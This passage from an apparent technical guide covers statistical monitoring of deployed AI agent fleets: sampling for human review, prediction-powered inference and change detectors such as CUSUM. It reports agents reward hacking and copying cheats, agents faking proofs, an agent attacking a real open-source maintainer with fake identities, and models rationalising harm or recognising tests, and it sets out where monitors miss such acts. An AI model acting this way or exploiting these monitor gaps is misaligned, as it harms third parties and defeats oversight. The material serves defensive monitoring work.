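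Flags make more useful strata. Suppose reviewers take 250 actions from the 1,000 flagged ones and 250 from the other 99,000. A flagged action has a 1 in 4 chance of review and an unflagged one a 1 in 396 chance. The raw rate of harmful actions in this sample would make the fleet look far more dangerous than it is. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each find as one divided by its chance of selection, so a harmful action counts as 4 if it was flagged and 396 if it was not. The total estimates the day's harmful actions without bias, because an action that has a 1 in 396 chance of counting as 396 counts as one on average.

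How much stratifying the sample helps depends on how many harmful actions the monitor flags. Under simple random sampling, perfect reviewers find 0.05 harmful actions a day, and the daily estimate of the fleet's ten has a standard error of about 45. If the monitor flags all ten, reviewers of the stratified sample find 2.5 a day and the standard error falls to about 5. If the monitor misses one, the standard error is about 21, nearly all of it due to that miss. If it misses five, the standard error is back to 45, and the estimate is no more precise than under simple random sampling. Stratifying also makes the monitor's blind spots slower to discover. If the monitor misses one harmful action a day, the average wait for a reviewer to see one rises from 200 days to 396.

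A common rule, Neyman allocation, gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of the results within it. If the organisation estimates that spread from past finds and has never found an unflagged harm, the rule assigns no reviews to the unflagged stratum, so the organisation will never find one. This is a good reason to keep a random floor, a share of reviews always reserved for randomly chosen actions.

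Pinterest's system gives each post its own chance of selection instead of using strata. That chance is roughly proportional to the post's views multiplied by a risk score from an automated model. The system adds a small constant to the score so that no post's chance is zero. An AI model then labels the selected posts, and people check some of its labels. Dobi and colleagues found that, compared with weighting by views alone, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas.

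Weighting the sample too heavily toward high-risk items can widen the margin of error. In the same team's simulation, weighting by the risk score narrowed the margin by about 46%, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Violations with low scores were then so unlikely to be picked that each one found had an enormous weight in the estimate. When the score became much less accurate, the estimates stayed almost unbiased, but their margins grew by 63%.

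Weighting doesn't protect the estimate against wrong labels, and when harm is rare, false reports distort it most. If the fleet's reviewers caught every harmful action but also called 1 in 1,000 harmless ones harmful, they would report a rate of about 11 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The standard Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the false-report rate *f* from the reported rate and divides the result by *r* − *f*, where *r* is the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. With human reviewers, it is easier to have a second person check every report of harm. Under the lottery, reviewers would make only about one false report every two days, so this would add almost no work.

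### Stretching the sample with automated judgments

An automated judge can read far more than people. In a study published on its alignment blog, OpenAI took a random sample of about 100,000 public conversations, had five of its models write new replies, and used an AI judge to grade the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The fleet's reviewers would need 200 days to read that many items once.

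However, an automated judge can be consistently wrong, and collecting more of its verdicts doesn't correct the error. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested an AI judge on 568 expert-labelled conversations between users and AI assistants. The experts had labelled 52.5% of the conversations risky, and the judge labelled 65.5% risky.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a random human sample to correct the judge. Let *M* be the share of unreviewed items that the judge calls harmful, *m* the share of reviewed items that it calls harmful, and *h* the share of reviewed items that people call harmful. The estimate is

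*h* + *η* × (*M* − *m*)

where *η* (eta) sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. With *η* at zero, only the human labels count. Because the reviewed items are a random sample, *M* and *m* are equal on average, so the judge's consistent errors cancel and the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. What the judge contributes is a correction for luck. If the human sample happened to include unusually many items that look bad, *m* will be higher than *M*, and the formula lowers the estimate. Merad and colleagues found that 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts were worth between 143 and 157 expert labels alone.

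Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turned this into an alarm. Their method makes such an estimate at every time step and averages all the estimates since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the true average exceeds an upper bound on the system's normal error rate by more than the margin the operator tolerates. Because the bounds allow for repeated checking, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 25%. An operator who checked an ordinary 95% interval every day would eventually get a false alarm. The operator can adjust *η* during monitoring, as long as each value depends only on earlier data.

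Researchers tested a prediction-powered monitor on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each step supplied one answer labelled by a human and 15 labelled by an AI judge. From step 200 onwards, the researchers fed in questions that the model couldn't answer correctly, and its average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the human labels raised an alarm at about step 530, while the prediction-powered monitor, which also used the AI judge's labels, raised one at about step 500.

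That modestly shortened the delay after the crossing, from 250 steps to 220. The judge's quality made a bigger difference. With the version that adjusts *η*, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest. Human labels were still necessary. In a separate test on images, the error rate crossed its limit at step 600 and the prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, but a monitor with no human labels for the incoming images never raised one during the test.

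The fleet would gain much less. Bad results were common in both the conversation and question-answering tests, while the fleet's harm rate is 1 in 10,000. The gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For rare harms, this is roughly the share of flags that are correct multiplied by the share of harms that the monitor flags. The fleet's monitor flags every harm, but only 1% of its flags are correct, so the product is 1%, and 500 random reviews would be worth about 505. With a more precise judge that flagged only 20 actions a day, including all ten harmful ones, they would be worth about 1,000. With its present monitor, the fleet does far better to use the flags to choose which actions people review.

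Merad and colleagues also point out that when the harm rate is averaged over a system's whole history, a long quiet period delays the alarm. Suppose the fleet's limit is twice its usual harm rate, and the rate suddenly rises tenfold. Even if the organisation knew each day's rate exactly, the average would take 13 days to cross the limit after 100 normal days, and 46 days after a normal year. They suggest averaging over a recent window instead. A 30-day average would cross the limit in four days however long the quiet period had been, though a shorter window leaves fewer reviews to average.

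## Which harms change an agent's record, and which signals show it

Random sampling treats every kind of harm alike. A change detector can find harm much faster, but only if the harm shifts something the organisation measures. If an agent has overpaid refunds since its first day, there is no change to detect. A detector may also miss an agent that deletes one database on an otherwise normal day, because that day's record looks much like any other.

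For change-point detection, harms fall into four kinds: sustained runs after a change, spread between agents, slow drift and single acts. A detector has the best chance of catching a sustained run and almost no chance of catching a single act.

### Sustained runs after a change

Tuesday's refund error would produce a sustained run of bad refunds. The 20 agents would keep misreading the order form, so each bad refund is evidence that more will follow. If nobody would otherwise have noticed for ten days, an alarm after two hours could prevent about 99% of the damage, provided that reviewers recognise the fault and somebody stops it.

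The change often comes from outside the organisation, because many organisations rent their models from a provider, which can alter a model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. In March of that year, developers also noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), this came to light through forum posts about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had gone off. The fleet would take 700,000 actions in that time.

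An agent can also change mid-run. Long-running agents periodically replace their record with a shorter summary, a step called *context compaction*, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that compaction can silently erase the operator's rules, especially local ones that standard safety tests rarely cover. For example, an agent might follow a rule against refunding more than the customer paid, then lose that rule when its record is compacted.

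*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. This kind of failure is easier to detect because the loop has a beginning and keeps producing evidence.

### Spread between agents

Agents that read one another's work can copy one another's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents had instructions to report an impossible task and not to tailor their code to the tests. Some cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty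 test expected. Earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading is called *reward hacking*.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated if it showed a cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated if it showed only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

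Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

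If those rates held in a real fleet, a review of an agent with a cheating neighbour would be 22 times as likely to find cheating as a review of any other agent. To target these reviews, the organisation would need to know whose output each agent reads, including through shared folders, code repositories and memory.

The neighbour comparison probably overstates how much agents copied each other, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had, and in a separate experiment, just seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. But the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are hard to explain without copying. A larger doubt is whether the result holds for other models and problems. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the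 faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Harm can make performance look better as it spreads. Agents could pass Vaid's faulty test only by cheating, so the pass rate rose as cheating spread. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones, and the group went on to "solve" all 34 remaining problems. A detector that looked only for rising failure rates would have missed this, so a sudden run of success should also count as a change.

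Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether bad behaviour spread between agents or the agents were already inclined to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that apparently picked up exploits from a message board, but notes that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. The distinction matters less for review than for science, because the bad behaviour clusters among connected agents in both cases.

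A detector may still be slow to notice the cluster, and a fault that reaches 30% of agents in three rounds doesn't leave much time. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) simulated networks of learning agents, some of them hostile, and looked for change points in their behaviour. The median delay in detecting violations was 71 steps, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 177 steps. These weren't language-model agents, and a step in the simulation doesn't correspond to a round in Vaid's networks.

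### Slow drift

Drift is a gradual departure from what an agent should be doing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing unusual at any single step.

The evidence that this happens to current agents is thin. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success for drifting systems, but the figure comes from a simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested actual models. The agents managed a stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while under pressure from news and messages to favour companies with low emissions. Drift was, in effect, the share of the money in stocks that served the wrong goal. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, but the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. One of the fleet's agents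 completes 30 steps in under two hours, so the result provides little evidence about drift over months.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and across all the experiments only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift. Drift inherited this way enters at a handover, which an organisation can log, so a reviewer could read the old agent's record before a new agent continues from it.

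Drift is harder to catch when it builds up gradually without a handover. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of the fleet's actions, or 1,000 a day, and that share rises steadily to 2% over 100 days. The daily total would rise by ten flags each day. Because the total already varies by about 30 either way, a detector comparing each day with the one before would miss the rise. A detector comparing each day with the original 1,000 would catch it after about ten days, when the total reached 1,100. The *baseline*, the record of normal behaviour against which a detector compares new observations, must therefore stay fixed long enough for the drift to show, because a baseline updated every week would drift along with the agents.

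### Single acts and the AISI incident

Each agent in the fleet has about five flagged actions on a normal day, and often three or seven by chance. One harmful action would raise the count from five to six, which no detector could distinguish from chance variation. An alarm would also come too late if the action had deleted a customer database.

The best-documented recent case of rare, serious acts comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it tested how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI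 cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

This happened in few runs. But in the worst run the agent continued for many steps, so a detector following that run would have had some signal to detect. The behavior also spread to some extent, because an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

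AISI's security team caught the agent through a much simpler signal, data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Tor traffic was a good signal because the agents had no ordinary reason to use it, so one occurrence was enough. For rare serious acts, a list of things that should never happen is probably more useful than any statistical baseline. But such a list can catch only what its writer thought to include, and an agent that had reached GitHub by a normal route would not have triggered an alert. AISI admits that its general security monitoring was not built to watch the evaluation.

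An agent's written reasoning may not reveal that it is about to do serious harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run from just before the malicious submission, with simulated tools, and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to show that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" prevented most attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

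Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, so a monitor that searched for such reasoning would have missed 43% to 89% of them. Mythos 5 also tended to convince itself that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A monitor that accepts such explanations will also let the attack through, as Anthropic's own monitor probably would have in a similar incident at the company.

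The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Mythos 5.1, the later version of Mythos 5, in 0.3%. These were cybersecurity challenges, very different from the fleet's refunds and emails, but they suggest that replacing one model with another can change the rate of a serious act two hundredfold. Newer Anthropic models also recognised alignment tests more often, so part of the improvement may disappear in real work.

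### What each signal responds to

An organisation can watch many things about its agents. The five in the table are all fairly easy to collect.

| Signal | Responds to | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor scores | Actions that look like known kinds of harm | Harm that the monitor misjudges |
| Tool errors | Broken tools, changed interfaces, loops | Harmful actions that succeed |
| Mix of action types | New or suddenly frequent kinds of action | A normal action with the wrong contents |
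| Text embeddings | Changes in topic, wording or model | One wrong number in a normal sentence |
| Known events | Recorded changes of model, tool, user or task | Unannounced changes, and whether a change does harm |

Several signals miss the $900 refund. The payment succeeds, so there is no tool error. These agents' job is to issue refunds, so the mix of actions stays the same, and the confirmation message differs from a correct one by a single digit. The remaining signals are the automated monitor, which does flag more of these agents' actions, and the known event, which is the new refund tool.

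Monitor scores are the closest of these signals to what the organisation cares about, but they are the hardest to interpret over time because they depend on the monitor as well as the agent. AISI refined one monitor for cheating several times and checked it against examples that people had found by hand, yet still treats its counts as lower bounds. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If scores fall after a model update, the agents could therefore have become safer, or the monitor could be detecting less of their misbehaviour.

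Tool errors and action types are very easy to count, and neither count depends on another model's judgment. But both can change for many harmless reasons. An outage at the payment provider would raise the error count of every agent that uses it, and more invoices arrive on the last day of the month than on the tenth.

An *embedding* turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A detector can use embeddings to measure how far an agent's recent output is from its earlier output. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends this measure, along with output length, for noticing when a provider has silently changed a model. But *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a new model version can shift the embeddings and make the old baseline meaningless. Embeddings are good for detecting that a model has changed, but they are a poor guide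 to whether the change matters.

Known events have no detection delay at all. To find out what an update changed, *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of requests and computing

*D* = requests whose outcome differs between the versions / all requests in the set

An outcome here is a broad type, such as answering, refusing, escalating or authorising an action. If 12 of 200 past tasks came out differently, *D* would be 6%, and the fleet's reviewers could read all 12 in an hour. *D* could be zero even if the agent refunded $900 instead of $90, because both count as "authorise a refund", so the set would also need checks of the content.

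### Dubey's monitors, trained on healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested how much a lightweight monitor can detect from such signals. The data are 2,823 agent runs using three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey deliberately introduced a fault in about 1,000 of these runs and recorded the step where it began.

At each step, the main monitor takes in a numerical summary of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent used and whether it failed. The monitor learns to predict the next step's values from healthy runs alone. On a new run, it measures how large each prediction error is relative to its usual errors. It then uses CUSUM, a method the next section explains, to accumulate errors that stay unusually large, keeping separate totals for the text,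 the uncertainty and the actions. It raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs not used for training would cross it.

This method takes about a fifth of a millisecond per step. It needs no examples of failure, which would suit the fleet because it has few confirmed harms to learn from. How well the method works depends heavily on the fault.

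| Fault | Share detected, across sets of runs |
|---|---|
| Looping: the agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade: a series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

Loops and tool errors disturb the agent's behaviour, but corrupted content often doesn't, because the agent carries on with the bad information. Dubey added measurements that compare a tool's results with the agent's request, which raised detection of content faults from 28% to 59%. Plausible wrong numbers still couldn't be detected without an outside reference. Every monitor that relied on how surprising each step was also failed to detect slow changes of goal.

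An AI judge had different weaknesses. In one set of runs, it caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases in which something had corrupted the agent's context. The lightweight monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in that set, though this was unusually good for it. Using both would therefore work better than using either alone.

Dubey's most practical result is that a monitor fitted on one model may need recalibrating before it works on another. The result is measured by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor fitted on Qwen 2.5 scored 0.527 on Llama 3.1 doing matched tasks, and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's own healthy runs, it scored 0.885.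 The first score was low because the monitor used the wrong baseline for normal behavior, not because the faults were harder to detect.

If the fleet changed models overnight and kept its old baseline, it might get a similar result. With one run per agent per day, a 75% false-alarm rate would mean about 150 false alarms a day from 200 agents, and somebody would probably switch the detector off. Even a change of setting can cause false alarms. Dubey warns that the healthy runs must have the same tools and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) as the runs being monitored.

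AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks runs, so a good score doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent failures that other researchers assembled. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected 4.8% of the failures, roughly what random alarms would have caught. Most failures gave the monitor too little time to detect them. In 61%, the run ended within three steps of the fault's onset, and the monitor caught none of those. Only 7% lasted nine steps or more, and it caught about half of them.

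A detector that restarts with every run can collect very little evidence in three steps. When a fault repeats across runs, a detector that tracks the whole group of agents from one run to the next can collect much more. Each bad refund takes an agent only one step, but 20 agents keep issuing them all afternoon, so the evidence accumulates. Tracking single runs makes sense for loops and for long campaigns like the one in AISI's worst run.

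Faults that researchers inject may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In Dubey's 30 runs with no injected faults, 11 failed. Seven of these stopped without giving an answer, and a five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven. Three others contained made-up counts, and the behavioural monitors caught one of them. Eleven failures are too few to settle the question, and Dubey does not claim otherwise.

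Simple checks also did better than the monitor in a larger comparison. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false positives in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at those failures, which inflated their result, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93%, again with no false positives. The fleet could similarly compare each refund with the original payment. That would catch the first $900 refund and leave the change detector for faults nobody has written a rule for.

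### A checklist for signals and baselines

1. Decide which kind of harm the signal is for. If it is a single serious act, require approval beforehand or review the action directly. If a fixed rule can catch the harm, write the rule.
2. Replay past incidents and see whether the signal would have moved, and how long before the harm ended. Then replay a few harmless disturbances, such as an outage or a month-end rush, to see whether it moves just as much.
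3. Group agents that share a tool, a model or a memory. If 20 agents' flag rate rises from 1% to 3%, it triples for the group, but the rate for the whole fleet only goes from 1% to 1.2%.
4. Collect the baseline with the model, tools, settings and workload that the detector will face, over at least one full cycle of the work. Set the threshold on healthy runs that played no part in fitting the detector.
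5. Have people review a random sample of the baseline, because a detector will treat any harm in it as normal. If perfect reviewers find nothing in 300 actions, the harm rate is probably below 1%. For the fleet that takes 25 hours, or 60% of one day's reviews.
6. Keep an old baseline alongside the recent one and compare new behaviour with both. The old one can reveal drift that the recent one has absorbed.
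7. Record every change of model, tool, task and user group, including changes to the monitor itself. Run a fixed set of test tasks every day as well, to catch the changes that a provider doesn't announce.
8. Decide in advance which changes retire the baseline. A new model version should. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a confirmed alarm may also mean rebuilding the detector's calibration. *Recursive Governance* would suspend the agent until it has passed validation on a new baseline. That is reasonable for agents that make payments, but expensive for all 200. The others could keep working under extra random review while the new baseline builds up, since for those days the detector has nothing valid to compare them with.

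## Control charts, CUSUM and other change detectors

Two numbers describe how well a change detector works. The *average run length* (ARL) is the average number of observations before a false alarm. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm for it. Neither number means much alone, because accepting more false alarms can shorten the delay.

One agent from the fleet serves as the example for comparing detectors. It takes 500 actions a day, and about five are flagged. One morning its flag rate rises from 1% to 3%, or 15 flags a day, and stays there.

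### Charts of daily counts

Walter Shewhart designed the oldest of these detectors, the control chart, for factories in the 1920s. The chart raises an alarm when a single observation *x* lies too far from its normal average *μ*, usually by more than three standard deviations *σ*:

alarm if |*x* − *μ*| > 3*σ*

For the agent, *x* can be the day's flag count. Its average is 5 and its standard deviation is √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2, so the upper limit is about 11.7 and the chart raises an alarm at 12 or more flags. The lower limit is below zero, so this chart can't detect a fall in flags. At the normal rate, chance alone causes an alarm about twice a year. If the rate rises to 3%, each day has an 82% chance of reaching 12 flags, so this chart, which is simple enough to run by hand, usually raises an alarm on the first evening.

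The chart does much worse on small changes because it judges each day's count separately. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, one day in 13 reaches 12 flags, and two weeks of seven or eight flags a day do not trigger an alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), an overview of the field, makes the same criticism.

The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) adds a memory. Each day it moves a running average *Z* part of the way towards the new count:

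new *Z* = *w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × old *Z*

With *w* = 0.2, today's count makes up 20% of the average, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. Averaging reduces random variation, so the limits can be tighter. In the long run, the standard deviation of *Z* is *σ* × √(*w*/(2 − *w*)), which here is a third of the daily standard deviation, and the upper limit falls from 11.7 flags to 7.2. A rate of 1.5% produces 7.5 flags a day and usually pushes *Z* over that limit in a little over a week. A smaller *w* gives older counts more weight, which helps detect small changes but slows the response to large ones.

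In Dubey's agent runs, a monitor that accumulated evidence detected more faults than one that judged each step separately. The difference was 9 percentage points when the run ended within three steps of the fault and 40 when it lasted nine steps or more.

### CUSUM by hand

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a detector that adds up evidence of a change, returns to zero when the evidence turns negative, and raises an alarm at a threshold. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. The evidence in each observation is a score:

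*s* = ln(probability of the observation after the change / its probability before)

A flag is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each flag scores ln 3 = 1.099. An unflagged action is slightly less likely after the change, so it scores ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204. The running total is

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *s*)

and the alarm comes when *S* reaches a threshold *H*. Six actions are enough to show how it moves:

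| Action | Flagged? | Score | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.020 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.099 | 1.099 |
| 3 | No | −0.020 | 1.078 |
| 4 | No | −0.020 | 1.058 |
| 5 | Yes | +1.099 | 2.156 |
| 6 | No | −0.020 | 2.136 |

It takes 54 unflagged actions to cancel the effect of a single flag on the total. Flags come about 100 actions apart at the normal rate, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If the rate is 3%, they come about 33 actions apart and the total climbs.

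Without the reset to zero, a normal month of 15,000 actions would take the total down to about −138. If a change then occurred, the total would take another three weeks to climb back to zero.

CUSUM also works on measurements, such as the time an agent takes over each task. For each measurement *x*, the detector adds *x* − *μ* − *K*, where the allowance *K* keeps ordinary variation from building up. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that *K* is half the smallest shift the user wants to catch quickly. They also note that the Page–Hinkley test, which machine-learning engineers often use to detect drift, is mathematically the same as CUSUM.

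However, people tend to set the baseline differently under the two names. Quality engineers fix *μ* in advance, often from an initial period of normal work. Users of the Page–Hinkley test usually average all observations so far, including the latest, so a change starts to alter the baseline as soon as it happens.

### How long the alarm takes

After the change, 3% of the agent's actions add 1.099 to the total and 97% subtract 0.0204, so the average gain per action is

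0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new behaviour and the old. It measures the average evidence per observation that the change has happened. It is zero when the two behaviours are identical and grows as they become easier to distinguish. Before the change, the average score is −0.0092, so the total tends to fall.

Halme and Koivunen give a simple rule for the threshold, which is that the ARL is at least *e*^*H*. Setting *H* = ln 10,000 = 9.21 therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 actions, or 20 days of this agent's work. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain:

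9.21 / 0.0132 ≈ 700 actions

That is 1.4 days, in which the agent collects about 21 flags instead of seven.

CUSUM looks no better than the daily chart here only because the guarantee is so cautious. If flags were independent and the normal rate were exactly 1%, this CUSUM would average over a million actions before a false alarm. A threshold of about 4.5 would be enough for an ARL of 10,000 and roughly halve the delay. With a threshold that matched the daily chart's two false alarms a year, CUSUM would detect the change in about 450 actions, a little under a day. Halme and Koivunen note that designers can find such thresholds by simulation.

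Grouping agents shortens the wait far more. The 20 refund agents together take 10,000 actions a day, so if all of them change at once, a CUSUM on their combined stream receives 700 actions in only 1.7 hours. But an ARL of 10,000 actions is now only one day. To guarantee 20 days again, the threshold must rise to ln 200,000 = 12.2, which increases the delay to about 930 actions, or 2.2 hours.

### Detectors that weigh every possible starting point

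CUSUM's total is the evidence for a change at whichever past moment makes a change look most likely. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* detector adds up the evidence for every possible moment. Let *L* be the ratio inside the logarithm above, which is 3 for a flag and 0.98 for an unflagged action. Then

new *R* = (1 + old *R*) × *L*

The 1 allows for a change that begins with the current action. For the six actions in the table, *R* is 0.98, 5.9, 6.8, 7.6, 25.9 and 26.4.

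Raising an alarm when *R* reaches 10,000 also guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, and this time the bound is close to the actual ARL. With independent flags at 1%, the ARL is between 10,000 and about 30,000, because the last flag can at most triple *R*. An organisation that sets its threshold from the guarantee, without simulation, would therefore get its alarm roughly twice as fast from Shiryaev–Roberts as from CUSUM.

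Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian detector, from the 1960s, gives the probability that a change has already happened. It needs one more input, the chance *ρ* that a change begins at any given action. It updates the odds of a change by

new odds = (old odds + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*) × *L*

If the organisation expects each agent to change about once every 20 days, *ρ* is 1 in 10,000. An alarm raised when the odds of a change reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, would be false at most 5% of the time. Reviewers would probably find that easier to use than an average run length. But the 5% depends on an accurate guess about *ρ*, and few organisations know how often their agents change. When *ρ* is small, the odds are close to *ρ* × *R*, so a Shiryaev–Roberts value of 10,000 corresponds here to a probability of about 50%.

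Bayesian online change-point detection keeps a probability for every possible number of observations since the last change. It can estimate when the change happened and learn the new flag rate, but its memory use grows with the number of observations unless the program discards unlikely possibilities.

| Detector | What it keeps in memory | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | Nothing but its limits | Large, sudden changes |
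| EWMA | One average | Moderate changes, and a dashboard that also shows the current rate |
| CUSUM | One total | Small, lasting changes of roughly known size |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | One total | The same, when nobody can simulate a threshold |
| Bayesian | One probability, or one for each possible starting point | Changes whose frequency is known, or whose date matters |

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

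Page had no proof that CUSUM was a good method. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, supplied the first one. He judged a detector by its worst average delay, assuming that the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable run of data. For CUSUM, that means a change that arrives when the total is at zero. Lorden proved that, as the required ARL grows, the smallest delay any detector can achieve approaches

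ln(ARL) / Kullback–Leibler divergence

and that CUSUM achieves it. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the condition about large ARLs. Among all detectors with a given ARL, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay.

Under the formula, a detector can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay, since each tenfold increase in the agent's ARL adds only ln 10/0.0132, or about 175 actions. A weak signal lengthens the delay much more, because halving the divergence doubles it.

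CUSUM is best only by this worst-case standard. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and set four detectors to the same ARL of 1,000. CUSUM had the smallest maximum delay, but Shiryaev–Roberts and the Bayesian detectors were faster when the change came later in the stream. A change in an agent that has worked normally for a month is closer to the later case.

### Where agent data break the assumptions

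The proofs assume that observations are independent, that the designer knows how the agent will behave after the change, and that normal behaviour stays the same, none of which holds for an AI agent.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* argues for treating an agent's work as one dependent process, in which tool results and users' replies shape what comes next. This dependence makes flags come in clusters. Nine flags in a row raise the statistic from zero to 9.9, past the threshold of 9.21. An agent that retried one harmless but suspicious-looking command nine times would set off an alarm by that alone, although such a run would almost never occur if flags were independent with a 1% rate. Clustering could put the true ARL far below a million actions, or even below the guaranteed 10,000.

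The 3% was also a guess. A CUSUM built for a rise from 1% to 3% has a positive average score only if the true rate exceeds about 1.8%. If the rate settled at 2%, the alarm would take around five days, and at 1.5% it would take more than a month. Guessing too low matters much less. If the rate rose to 5%, the same CUSUM would raise the alarm after about 260 actions, compared with about 220 for one built for 5%. The designer should therefore build the CUSUM for the smallest change worth investigating.

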